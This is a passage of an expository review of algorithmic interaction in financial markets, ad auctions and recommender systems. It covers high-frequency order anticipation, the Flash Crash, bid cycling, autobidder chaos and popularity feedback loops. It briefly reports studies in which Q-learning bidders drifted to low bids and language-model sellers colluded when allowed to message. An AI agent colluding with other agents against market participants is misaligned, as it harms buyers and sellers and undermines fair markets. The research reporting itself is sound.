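High-frequency trading is the best-documented case of programs responding to each other, because exchanges record orders to a fraction of a second. The firms that do it use algorithms and very fast connections to trade with their own money. Brogaard and colleagues found that these firms corrected pricing errors a few seconds ahead, but did not establish how the firms knew which way the price would go. They may have reacted to news faster than everyone else, or worked out what other traders were about to do.

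### Spotting a large order from its first pieces

A pension fund that wants to buy 100,000 shares will rarely order them all at once, because that would push up the price. It buys a few hundred at a time over hours or days. This creates a pattern in the order flow, where one purchase tends to follow another.

The same pattern could come from traders copying each other. *Why is equity order flow so persistent?* (Tóth, Palit and colleagues, 2011) tests the two explanations on more than 39 million orders for six London shares between 2000 and 2009, each with a code for the exchange member that placed it. Orders from the same member accounted for about 75% of the correlation between one order and the next, and for all of the correlation between orders more than about ten apart. In the paper's basic model of copying, they would have accounted for less than a tenth. Members also act as brokers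 for many clients, so the codes don't identify individual investors, but no version of the copying model fitted any of the 102 samples. So over periods of up to a few hours, order flow is predictable mostly because some traders haven't finished buying or selling.

With made-up numbers, a program could exploit this as follows:

1. The program starts by assuming a 10% chance that a large buyer is at work. Without one, half of all trades are purchases. With one, 70% are.
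2. Nine of the next ten trades are purchases. This is about 12 times as likely if there is a large buyer, so the program raises its estimate from 10% to 58%.
3. It buys 2,000 shares at $50.00.
4. The fund's remaining purchases push the price up to $50.05. The program sells its shares at $50.04 on the way, often to the fund itself, and makes $80.

The program has learned nothing about the company. If the fund's analysts have learned something, the program gets that information into the price sooner but takes some of the profit from it. In the simplified version of Kyle's model, the informed trader gained 5 on average. If faster traders took 2 of that, leaving 3, research costing 4 would no longer be worth doing.

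### Do fast traders really do this?

*Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?* (Hirschey, 2021) provides the best direct evidence. NASDAQ supplied trades from 2009 and marked each trader as a high-frequency firm or not. Hirschey looked only at aggressive trades, in which a trader accepts a price that someone else has posted. Every second, he ranked stocks by how heavily the high-frequency firms were buying them, and then tracked what everyone else did.

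Hirschey's 2012 dissertation, *Predictability in Order Flow*, is an earlier version of the work and reports the size of the effect. In the 30 seconds after fast firms bought a stock most heavily, other traders' net aggressive buying came to 0.66 standard deviations, or about 28 more shares bought than sold for a typical stock. Prices also rose afterwards, and the pattern for sales was the mirror image.

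The pattern remained when Hirschey excluded periods with news about the company, which suggests that fast firms were not just reacting first to news that slower traders acted on later. It also remained when he accounted for slower traders' tendency to follow their own purchases with more purchases, and for the possibility that they were chasing price rises the fast firms had caused. Some fast firms were consistently better than others at trading ahead of slower traders. The effect was also stronger when slower traders found it harder to disguise their orders, which faster news reading would not obviously explain. Still, 28 shares is a small quantity, and this kind of average shows that anticipation happens but not what fraction of trading it makes up.

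Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys* popularized a more dramatic claim, that a fast firm sees an investor's order arrive at one exchange, guesses that the same investor has sent another order to a second exchange, and gets its own order there first. Aquilina and Ysusi (2016), in *Are high-frequency traders anticipating the order flow?*, tested this for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. They had a year of order records from 2013 for 120 shares on three venues, which together handled about 85% of on-exchange trading in UK shares. Unlike most researchers, they could see which firm had placed each order.

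Aquilina and Ysusi found pairs of orders that a slower firm had sent to different venues within three milliseconds of each other. They checked whether fast firms cancelled, changed or placed orders in between in a way that suggested they anticipated the second order. This happened in fewer than 6.5% of cases, and no more often than between unrelated orders. Aquilina and Ysusi suggest that the UK might differ from the United States because its venues are only a few miles apart, and because UK brokers don't have to send an order to whichever venue shows the best price, which makes their next move harder to guess.

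Over longer periods, Aquilina and Ysusi's results look more like Hirschey's. When a slower firm made a small or medium-sized trade, the fast firm on the other side had started about 4% of the previous ten trades, compared with about 8% for the largest trades. Slower firms also kept buying for 30 seconds after fast firms had bought heavily, though less than in the United States. Aquilina and Ysusi could not tell whether the fast firms were forecasting orders or reacting sooner to the same news.

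The two studies are compatible. Both find signs of anticipation over seconds, when a program has had time to detect several pieces of an order. The UK study rejects only the idea that fast firms routinely anticipate orders within a few thousandths of a second.

### Races for a price that is out of date

Much of the activity at very short intervals is instead a race to react to the same price change. Suppose a firm is offering a share in London at £100.01 when the price of a related contract jumps, making the share worth £100.02. Several fast firms try to buy at the old price while the firm that posted it tries to cancel, and whoever's message reaches the exchange first succeeds.

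Ordinary market data show only the winner of such a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used London Stock Exchange records that also include failed attempts to trade or cancel. It found about one race per minute for each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

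The average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price change. Across all trading, the researchers estimate that races cost about 0.5 basis points, or £50 for every £1 million traded. Firms that post prices expect to lose some races, so they charge everyone slightly more. The researchers estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year.

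In a race, firms compete to act first on information that all of them have or are about to have. A firm can win without modeling its rivals, because it would send the same message at the same moment whatever it believed about them. The winner also doesn't discover anything that the others would have missed. Racing is a response to other traders in the sense that the signal often comes from other people's trades in another market. But it involves little second-order prediction, except that firms allow for losing races when they set their prices.

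### Counting the reactions

Another way to measure how much traders respond to each other is to estimate the market's feedback gain from the timing of price changes. The model that researchers usually fit for this is a *Hawkes process*:

rate of events now = background rate + what remains of the boosts from past events.

The events are often changes in the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. In this model, researchers call the feedback gain g the *branching ratio*. With a ratio of 0.7, 30 events from outside produce 100 events in total, 70 of them triggered by earlier events.

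Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette made the first such estimates in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, using the E-mini, a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of US shares. They estimated a ratio of about 0.3 from 1998 to mid-2000, rising to 0.6 by late 2002 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They concluded that the increase came mainly from the spread of automated trading over the same years.

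In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) studied the same contract and found a ratio of about 1 throughout the period from 1998 to 2011. They attribute the difference to Filimonov and Sornette's use of 10- to 30-minute windows, which missed slower reactions. When they applied the earlier method to artificial data with a true ratio of 1 and gradually faster reactions, it produced a ratio below 1 that rose over the years, much like the original finding. If they are right, automation sped up traders' reactions without increasing how much they reacted.

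In reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2013) showed that the method can also find reactions where there are none. Suppose events arrive independently, at 100 an hour in busy periods and 10 an hour in quiet ones, with each taking up half the day. The average rate is 55 an hour, but because most events fall in busy periods, the average rate around a randomly chosen event is about 92. Anyone who fits a model with a constant background rate to these events will wrongly conclude that they trigger each other. In the paper's tests on data of this kind, the estimated ratio was close to 1 when the true ratio was 0.

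They stood by their own lower estimates, which used windows short enough for the background to change little. Estimates over short windows leave out slow reactions, while estimates over long windows count changes in the background as reactions. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, concede that a ratio of 1 is correct only if the model describes markets exactly, which they think unlikely.

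Flaws in the data can also inflate the measured branching ratio. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (Lee, 2026) examined eight US shares using a feed that combines prices from more than a dozen exchanges. When a price rises by a cent, the exchanges' updates reach the feed at slightly different times, so it often records two half-cent moves less than a thousandth of a second apart. For most of these shares, such artefacts made up about half of all recorded changes, and the model classified them as reactions. The measured ratio was roughly 0.5 plus half of the true ratio, so a true ratio of 0.2 would be measured as 0.6, and 0.6 as 0.8.

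The artefact Lee identified cannot explain the E-mini results, because that contract trades on a single exchange. Clustering also remained after Lee removed the false events, mostly with delays between a hundredth of a second and 30 seconds. But the total ratio still changed by a factor of up to 1.7 depending on how finely the background could vary in the model. Lee therefore recommends reporting only reactions within one and ten seconds, which the data constrain much more tightly.

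Even a perfect estimate would include some trades that are not responses to *other* traders. If a fund splits one purchase into 200 orders, the model may count the later orders as reactions to the earlier ones. Tóth and colleagues' results suggest that this is common. If two firms respond to the same announcement a second apart, the second firm's trade will also look like a reaction to the first's.

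The ratio may not be much use as a warning signal either. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) estimates that the ratio is close to 1 in markets for same-day electricity. But it was only 0.0025 higher when the market was under stress, and it was higher in barely more than half of the contracts.

### Price jumps without news

If traders mostly respond to each other, many large price moves should occur without news, and they do. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* cites studies of both daily and much faster price changes in which news explained only a small fraction of the movement.

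Price jumps that follow news also look different from those that don't. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) matched jumps to news about individual companies. Volatility rose abruptly after news, whereas without news it tended to build up before the jump and took longer to fade. *Riding Wavelets* (2024) classified jumps by the price patterns around them and found that many had no connection with news, including some that hit several shares at once.

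One objection is that news may be private or hard to measure. The essay *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) replies that the market's internal state is then what matters, such as how much traders have borrowed and which positions they hold, because it determines whether a small disturbance grows. This explains well why some disturbances become large, but it doesn't show where they came from. Activity would also build up before a jump if a trader with private information split a purchase into smaller orders, or if a fund had to sell because its clients wanted their money back. The share of jumps without public news is therefore at best an upper limit on the share that traders cause by reacting to each other.

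### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The best-known price collapse without matching news began with a sale of this kind. US shares had already fallen that day because of worries about Greek debt. In the afternoon they dropped another 5% or so within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It gives this sequence for the E-mini:

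| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency firms, which had been buying, sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
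| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |

The selling program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This was meant to keep it from overwhelming the market, on the assumption that high volume means many willing buyers. But volume also rose when fast firms passed the same contracts back and forth. If this raised volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, the program would sell 5,400 a minute instead of 1,800, even if nobody new wanted to buy. Like the two booksellers' programs on Amazon, it took other programs' output as its input and had no check for results that made no sense.

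*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records that identify the account behind each E-mini trade. It found that the most active high-frequency firms traded during the crash much as they had on the three previous days. These firms kept their holdings small and sold soon after buying. That works when other buyers are waiting, but it left them unable to absorb a sale of this size. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the firms did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the selling made prices more volatile.

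The accounts differ most over how much blame the selling program deserves. The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected that the program accounted for less than 9% of volume while it ran, and that more than half of its sales came as the market was rising. The regulators' figures are consistent with the second point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. Its sales alone therefore can't have been enough to cause a crash. They seem to have done so much damage because buyers were withdrawing at the time. Prices recovered straight after the pause, which suggests that the pause gave buyers time to return, though a single event isn't enough to prove it.

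In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. In 2016, he pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as *spoofing*. How much his orders mattered is still disputed. But spoofing works only because other traders use visible orders to predict what will happen next, so to the extent that his orders contributed to the crash, second-order prediction did too.

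Filimonov and Sornette's 2012 estimates support the idea that the crash fed on itself. The branching ratio, which averaged 72%, rose to 95% at the worst moment. On April 27, when shares fell by a similar amount after a downgrade of Greece's debt, the ratio hardly changed. They also report that it was already abnormally high at 2:30, before prices collapsed, and suggest using it to forecast crashes. This is weak evidence for a forecasting tool, because they called a reading abnormal if it was in the top 5%. With a new reading every five minutes, about four a day would qualify. A sudden burst of activity can also raise the estimate by itself, as they showed a year later.

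Simple reactions seem to have contributed more to the crash than programs forecasting each other did. The selling program responded to volume, and the fast firms to their own holdings. The episode resembles August 2007, when funds also had to get rid of similar positions while few others would buy. But this time the recovery began within seconds, perhaps because the fast firms held so little that they had few losses to cover.

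### Fast firms that act alike

The fast firms traded the same way at the same time on May 6, which was not unusual for them. *Interactions among High-Frequency Traders* (Benos, Brugler and colleagues, working paper 2016, journal version 2017) studied individual high-frequency firms in the UK stock market and found that their orders, positions and volumes moved together more closely than those of a comparison group of investment banks.

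Benos and colleagues tested whether the firms pushed prices away from the fundamental by looking at what happened after they bought or sold together. If the firms had merely been following each other, the price should have moved back once they stopped. Instead, the price change was permanent, which suggests that the firms were acting on the same information. Benos and colleagues conclude that trading together in this way does not generally distort prices.

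This fits what Chaboud and colleagues found in currency markets, and it counts against the idea that fast firms spend most of their time chasing each other's trades. But "information" here can include knowledge of someone else's unfinished order. If a fund is buying because its analysts have found something, firms that detect the fund's order and buy too will also cause a permanent price rise. The result shows that the trading fast firms have in common usually moves prices in a justified direction, but not whether the firms were responding to news or to other traders. Like the currency result, it is also an average, so it could hide a few minutes when that trading moved prices in an unjustified direction.

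### Data that could settle the question

Nobody has yet measured what share of trading is mutual prediction. Measuring it would require identifying the trades that a program would have made differently, or not at all, if it hadn't forecast what other traders would do. Researchers can't identify those trades from exchange records alone, even when the records name the traders. *Intraday Forecasting Ability and Liquidity Provision of Institutional Traders* (2026) found fewer than five traders whose own trades tended to follow those of their clients, and notes that this pattern doesn't establish that they were exploiting their clients' orders.

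Researchers would first need to know which trades belong to the same large order, so that they could separate a trader's continued buying from other people's reactions to it. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) studies Hyperliquid, a trading venue that comes close to providing this information. Its records link every trade to an address, and traders can choose a built-in service that visibly splits a large order into pieces and submits one every 30 seconds, for between five minutes and a day. Others split their orders privately, and researchers have to reconstruct these orders from the trades. Comparing how prices move during the two kinds of order could show how much traders gain from knowing what is coming. But traders who let everyone see their orders may be the ones with no private information to protect, which could explain some of the difference in price movements.

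An experiment would avoid that problem. A large fund could randomly choose which of its orders to split at regular intervals and which to split unpredictably. If fast firms bought earlier and the fund paid more when the intervals were regular, the firms would probably be anticipating its orders, because the fund's information about the companies would be the same on average in both groups.

Regulators could also ask trading firms to rerun their programs on recorded data, once with all their usual inputs and once without those that describe other traders' orders. The difference in trades would directly estimate how much each program relies on predicting others. The estimate would apply to only one firm at a time, since in a real market the other programs would respond to the change.

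## Advertising auctions: do bidding programs settle?

When someone searches the web or opens a page, software often bids for the chance to show them an advertisement. The underlying value in these auctions is what a click is worth to the advertiser, which depends on how likely the person is to buy something. How the auction sets the price largely determines whether an advertiser also needs to predict its rivals. The companies that run these auctions have changed the pricing rule several times, which helps to separate the effects of the rules from the effects of the bidders.

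### Bids that climb and collapse

Overture, which Yahoo later bought, began auctioning places in search results in 1997. As Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz explain in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (2006), each advertiser bid an amount per click for a keyword, and the ads appeared in descending order of bids. An advertiser paid its own bid for each click and could change that bid at any time.

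In their example, the top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the second slot gets 100. Advertisers A, B and C value a click at $10, $4 and $2.

1. C won't pay more than $2.00, so B bids $2.01 to be sure of a slot. A bids $2.02 to take the top one.
2. B bids $2.03, A answers with $2.04, and they continue a cent at a time.
3. Once A bids $3.00, B would have to pay $3.01 for the top slot and would make 200 × $0.99 = $198 an hour. The second slot at $2.01 brings in 100 × $1.99 = $199, so B drops back.
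4. A cuts its bid to $2.02, and the climb starts again.

The value of a click never changes during this cycle, but A, who values clicks most, holds the top slot only about half the time. The clicks are worth $2,400 an hour to the advertisers when A is on top and $1,800 when B is, so the cycle wastes about an eighth of the possible value.

Bidding speed can matter more than the value of a click in such an auction. Suppose A has a fast bidding program, while B and C change their bids by hand once a day. B can't gain by bidding above $2.01, because A's program will outbid it at once. The search company then earns at most $2.02 a click, and Edelman and colleagues point out that this would be true even if A and B valued clicks far more.

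Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, found the same pattern in Overture's records of bids on 1,000 leading keywords between June 2002 and June 2003. For most keywords, most of the time, bids repeatedly rose gradually and then fell suddenly. Some advertisers used software that raised their bids by a cent whenever this would win a higher place, and lowered them when they were paying more than they needed to keep their place.

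Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what the cycles cost Overture by comparing its revenue with that of a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which charges each advertiser for the value the others lose because of its presence. In the example, A moves B down a slot and pushes C off the page, which costs them a total of $600 an hour, so A would pay $600 an hour. Under this rule, an advertiser does best to bid what a click is worth to it, whatever the others do.

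They estimate that such an auction would have raised revenue by more than 7% for keywords with at least ten bidders, but lowered it by about a third for the average keyword. They took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as the value of a click. That is probably too low, so the alternative auction would probably have done better than these estimates. The cycles were common, but the evidence that they cost Overture money comes mainly from keywords with many bidders.

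### Charging the next-highest bid

Google introduced a different rule in February 2002, and Overture later adopted it. Each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser just below it, plus a cent. If A, B and C bid their true values, A pays about $4 a click and B about $2. A has no reason to lower its bid to just above B's, because its own bid no longer sets its price.

With only one slot, this is a *second-price auction*, in which the winner pays the highest losing bid. An advertiser in that auction can bid its true value and ignore its rivals. With several slots, it may need to track their bids. Suppose the second slot gets 180 clicks an hour instead of 100. If A bids $10, it takes the top slot and makes 200 × $6 = $1,200. If A bids $3, it takes the second slot at about $2 a click and makes 180 × $8 = $1,440. A has to know roughly what B and C are bidding to tell that the lower bid is better.

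To check whether bidding had become stable, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded which ads appeared for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes in March and April 2005. The median time an ad stayed on top was only 14 minutes on both sites, too short for the value of a click to have changed much. For "mesothelioma" on Yahoo, two websites kept replacing each other.

However, the median exaggerates the instability because very short stays count as much as long ones. In the researchers' record for "arthritis" on Google, one site was on top about 98% of the time, and another appeared there for single seven-minute intervals. The researchers also couldn't see the bids, so some of the changes may have had technical causes. Edelman and colleagues cite a study of Google's own data by Hal Varian, which found that a stable equilibrium described prices reasonably well. The new rule seems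 to have reduced the gain from watching rivals without removing it.

### Forecasting the highest rival bid

Display advertising, which appears on ordinary web pages, later moved in the opposite direction. In 2019 Google switched its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to *first-price*, where the winner pays its own bid. One advantage is that winners can easily check what they should pay, whereas a second price depends on a rival's bid that they may not be able to see.

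In a first-price auction, an advertiser that bids its full value gains nothing by winning. Bidding software therefore *shades* its bids, lowering them towards the least that is likely to win. It chooses the bid that maximises

expected gain = (value − bid) × chance of winning.

Suppose a chance to show an ad is worth $5. The software first forecasts that the highest rival bid will be $2, $3 or $4, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. It later changes the probabilities to 70%, 20% and 10%.

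| Bid | Expected gain, first forecast | Expected gain, second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| $2.01 | $1.50 | $2.09 |
| $3.01 | $1.59 | $1.79 |
| $4.01 | $0.99 | $0.99 |

The best bid falls from $3.01 to $2.01, although the ad is still worth $5. In a second-price auction, the software would bid $5 under either forecast. Estimating the ad's value requires predicting the customer, while estimating the chances of winning requires predicting rivals. A company can do one well and the other badly.

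When advertisers shade their bids, the ad can still go to the one that values it most. If two advertisers' values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, each does best to bid half its value when the other does the same, so the one with the higher value wins. In less symmetrical cases the wrong advertiser can win, but Yaonan Jin and Pinyan Lu have proved that a first-price auction in equilibrium achieves at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86%, of the best possible total value. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) cites this result. The result assumes that bidders reach an equilibrium, which learning programs may not do.

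### Programs that learn to bid low

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had pairs of Q-learning programs bid against each other a million times. Both programs valued the item at 1 and could bid anything from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each program kept a score for each possible bid but no memory of earlier auctions. After each auction, it learned only whether it had won and what it had earned.

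In second-price auctions, both programs ended up bidding 0.95, the competitive outcome. In first-price auctions, the average winning bid was only 0.24. The programs kept no record of past bids, so they could not have been punishing each other for particular ones.

Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to what the winner learns after the two programs stop bidding the same amount. Suppose both bid 0.20 until one tries a higher bid and starts winning every time. In a second-price auction, the winner pays 0.20 however high it bids, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid. In a first-price auction, it earns most by bidding 0.25, just above its rival. When the rival also raises its bid to 0.25, each wins half the time again but pays more than before. The score for 0.25 then falls until both return to 0.20.

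The researchers also tested whether the results differed because high bids are harder to discover by random experiment in a first-price auction, where many of them earn less than a shared low bid. The results hardly changed when the programs could try only neighbouring bids, which removes that difference between the auctions. Starting both programs at 0.40 didn't keep second-price bids low either. Low bids did appear in second-price auctions when the researchers gave the programs an artificial pull towards lower bids.

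The low bids largely disappeared when each program received the lowest bid that would have won, which let it calculate what every possible bid would have earned. If both programs have moved from 0.30 to 0.40, each calculates that 0.30 would now lose, lowers its score for that bid, and doesn't go back to it. Google began giving bidders this information when it switched to first-price auctions.

This seems to conflict with Dou and colleagues' trading experiment, in which *hiding* the last price eliminated the collusive profit. Their programs remembered the price and used it to decide when to trade aggressively, while Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs used the information only to score alternative bids. A bidding program with a memory might use the information for both purposes, so more information would not necessarily make an auction more competitive. Fish and colleagues gave the same feedback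 to pairs of language models in a first-price auction and report that their findings on high prices extend to auctions.

### Bidding to a target

Many advertisers now let a program, called an *autobidder*, bid for them. They give it a budget or a target, such as winning as many sales as possible at no more than $2 each. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) divides the autobidder's work into three tasks: predicting what each click is worth, forecasting the competition, and setting bids that meet the target.

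When an autobidder has to meet a target, its best bid can depend on rivals' bids even in a second-price auction. Suppose two ad slots are worth $10 each and the highest rival bids are $6 and $13. A bidder that maximizes profit bids $10 on each and wins only the first. An autobidder set to win as much value as it can, without paying more than the total is worth, bids $13.10 on each and pays $19 for slots worth $20. If the rival on the first slot raises its bid from $6 to $8, the two slots would cost $21, and the autobidder has to give up the second one.

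Paes Leme and colleagues model autobidders that multiply all their value estimates by one number. Each autobidder raises this multiplier when it beats its target and lowers it when it falls short. The paper's results depend on how many autobidders there are and which ones compete with each other.

- **Two autobidders** always settle, provided their multipliers stay bounded, but not always on a good outcome. In one example, each values one item at 2 and the other at 1. Unless they start exactly level, one becomes aggressive and takes both items, so the total value is 3 instead of the possible 4.
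- **Three autobidders** can cycle. Suppose A competes for B's favourite item, B for C's, and C for A's. When A bids more, B has to pay more and cuts its bids. C's favourite item gets cheaper, so C bids more, which forces A to bid less. The same changes then go round in reverse.
- **Nine autobidders**, arranged as three linked groups of three, can follow a path that combines two rhythms and never exactly repeats.

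*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that autobidders can imitate a wide class of other systems to any desired accuracy, including an electronic circuit known for its chaotic behaviour. In the paper's simulation of that circuit, a small error in the starting bids grew about tenfold every 16 units of the model's time. The chaos appeared even when the autobidders adjusted smoothly and continuously, whereas the forecasters in Piliouras and Yu's model settled down if they adjusted slowly enough. When autobidders adjust in large jumps instead, two autobidders and two items are enough to produce chaos.

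The autobidders in both papers have perfect estimates of what everything is worth, and Paes Leme and colleagues also assume perfect forecasts of the competition, so better prediction of customers would not prevent the instability. But the researchers designed these markets to show what is possible, and the smooth form of chaos needs an elaborate arrangement of items and minimum prices. The papers don't measure how often real advertising markets behave this way.

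The harm from unstable bids can also be limited. The autobidders in Paes Leme and colleagues' model meet their targets on average over time even while their bids cycle. Anagnostides and colleagues cite two proofs that closely related autobidders achieve at least half of the best possible total value, whether or not their bids settle. This total counts each advertiser's value only up to what it can pay. Half is a weak guarantee, but it limits how much value these autobidders can lose when their bids don't settle.

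Changing the payment rule can remove the cycles. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated auctions in which the winner paid a mixture of its own bid and the second-highest bid. Bids settled once the second-highest bid counted for less than about 85% of the price. They also proved that in pure first-price auctions, every autobidder ends up bidding exactly its value. However, these autobidders never learn to bid below their value, and one that did could do better, so the stability may not last once bidders look for better strategies.

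### How often learning settles

In auctions and other settings where a program learns the best response to its rivals, that response keeps changing because the rivals are learning too. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game*, found chaos in a version of rock-paper-scissors where each player gradually adjusted how often it chose each move.

That game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The chaos doesn't reduce the players' average scores over time. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a model in which chaos does reduce average scores, because agents whose interests are closely aligned keep failing to coordinate their use of shared resources. Whether unstable learning lowers scores therefore depends on the game.

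Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, tested whether such behaviour is unusual by generating games at random. Each game had two players, each with 50 possible moves. The players gradually came to favour moves that would have done well. Some pairs settled, some cycled, and others became so erratic that even a careful observer would have struggled to predict their moves from past play. Pairs were most likely to settle when the game was nearly zero-sum and the players had short memories. This is partly because players who forget quickly never build up much preference for any move, so they keep choosing almost at random.

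Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for *best-reply cycles* in random games. In such a cycle, each player keeps making the best reply to the other's last move, and both eventually return to where they started, as A and B do in their bidding. When each player had ten possible moves and the payoffs mostly conflicted (a correlation of −0.7), 97.3% of the games had at least one such cycle.

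Having a cycle doesn't mean that learning must fail, because the same game can also contain a resting point that the players might reach first. Pangallo and colleagues estimated the chance of not settling by

moves in cycles / (moves in cycles + resting points).

A game with one cycle of two moves per player and one resting point scores 2/3. The score was compared with simulations of six learning rules in 1,000 games with 20 moves per player. The score explained more than three-quarters of the variation in how often each rule failed to settle.

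One of the six rules assumed that the opponent was learning, predicted its next move, and responded to that prediction. This rule also often failed to settle in games with many cycles. So if agents are cycling, making each of them better at second-order prediction may only change how they cycle.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla found in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2018) that the range of conditions in which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. But these results are about random games, and people design auctions. A one-item second-price auction gives profit-seeking bidders a best bid that doesn't depend on what others bid, which a random game rarely does. The theory is a good reason not to assume that learning will settle, but it can't establish how a particular auction will behave.

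### How much the rules decide

The auction rule looks decisive in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment, where the same programs paid four times as much under one rule as under the other. Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, tested whether this holds for other kinds of bidder. The version revised in March 2026 reports six sets of simulations. Some used Q-learning, and others *contextual bandits*, programs that learn the best bid for given circumstances. The rest used *pacing* programs, which spread a limited budget over many auctions, as much real advertising software does.

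| Bidding program | First-price revenue compared with second-price |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | 0.8% higher |
| Q-learning, varying values | 11% lower |
| Contextual bandits, two types | 9% and 19% lower |
| Budget pacing, two types | 9% and 29% higher |

The better rule for the seller therefore depends on the bidders. Even with Q-learning and fixed values, Rawat found almost no difference on average, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz found a gap between 0.24 and 0.95. Rawat varied many settings at once, including how the programs updated their scores and the weight they gave future profit, so the large gap probably appears only with particular combinations of settings.

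Competition affected revenue more than the rule did. The number of bidders had the largest effect in all four sets without budgets, and the size of the budgets had the largest effect in the other two. Moving from tight to loose budgets changed revenue by 72% to 94% of its average. The programs' learning settings, such as how fast they learned or how much they explored, had comparatively little effect.

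Rawat measured revenue but not why bids were low, and warns that revenue alone can mislead. Programs may make the same low bids whether they are short of money or have learned to collude. A company that mistook tight budgets for collusion might switch to second-price auctions, which in these simulations would reduce its revenue further.

A bidder's abilities can still matter when they let it do something new. For example, a bidding program faster than its human rivals can hold Overture-style prices near the third advertiser's value. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models acted as buyers and sellers in a market where both sides name prices. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other, and mixing different models did not always reduce collusion. Collusion through messages is explicit rather than tacit, and the market's designer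 can decide whether to allow messages.

The payment rule strongly affects how much bidders gain by predicting each other, but it can't by itself guarantee stable or competitive bids. In a second-price auction for one item, a bidder that wants profit gains nothing by predicting its rivals, but a bidder with a spending target has to predict them. Companies that run auctions therefore need to know the bidding programs' goals and the number of serious competitors before they choose a rule. The evidence so far suggests that differences in sophistication between programs with the same goal matter less, though most of it comes from programs much simpler than current AI systems.

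## Recommender systems: what is learned from behaviour the system caused?

A recommender system chooses which songs, videos or posts a service shows each user. The fundamental is whether the user likes them, but the system usually can't observe that. It observes what people play, click or share, and it has already influenced those choices by deciding what to show. It trains on those choices, uses the results to decide what to show next, and then trains on the new choices. This is a case of performative prediction. Users also influence each other, because each user's choices affect what the system shows everyone else.

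### Two equally good songs

Pólya's urn, a simple mathematical model, shows how this loop can go wrong. Two equally good songs start with one play each. The service recommends each song with a probability equal to its share of past plays, and listeners play whatever it recommends.

After one new play, one song has two of the three plays, so it has a two-thirds chance of getting the next one. After two new plays, the possible splits are 3–1, 2–2 and 1–3, each with a probability of one-third. Likewise, after 100 new plays, all 101 possible splits are equally likely. Each song's share eventually settles, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely. Half the time, one song ends up with more than three-quarters of the plays, which looks like a stable preference even though listeners like both songs equally.

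The feedback gain here is exactly 1, because a song that is 10 points ahead can expect to stay 10 points ahead. Showing some songs at random supplies an anchor. Suppose that one time in ten, the service ignores past plays and picks either song with equal probability. Then

chance that song A gets the next play = 0.05 + 0.9 × A's share of past plays.

This has the same form as Sonnemans and Tuinstra's equation. The resting point is 0.05/(1 − 0.9), or 50%, which is right for two equally good songs. If the songs differ in quality, the service can use those occasions to offer both in random order and let listeners choose. If 60% choose A, A's share will move towards 60%.

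Random recommendations correct an accidental lead slowly because old plays still count. If 10% of recommendations are random, halving the lead takes about 1,000 times as many plays as the songs already have. If 50% are random, it takes only four times as many, but half of the recommendations then make no use of what the service has learned. It is better to judge the songs only by the random recommendations, which provide 100 unbiased observations in every 1,000 plays at the 10% rate.

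### Eight versions of one music market

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested with real people how much a song's existing popularity makes it more popular. The study's website, Music Lab, let 14,341 participants listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split the second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started from zero.

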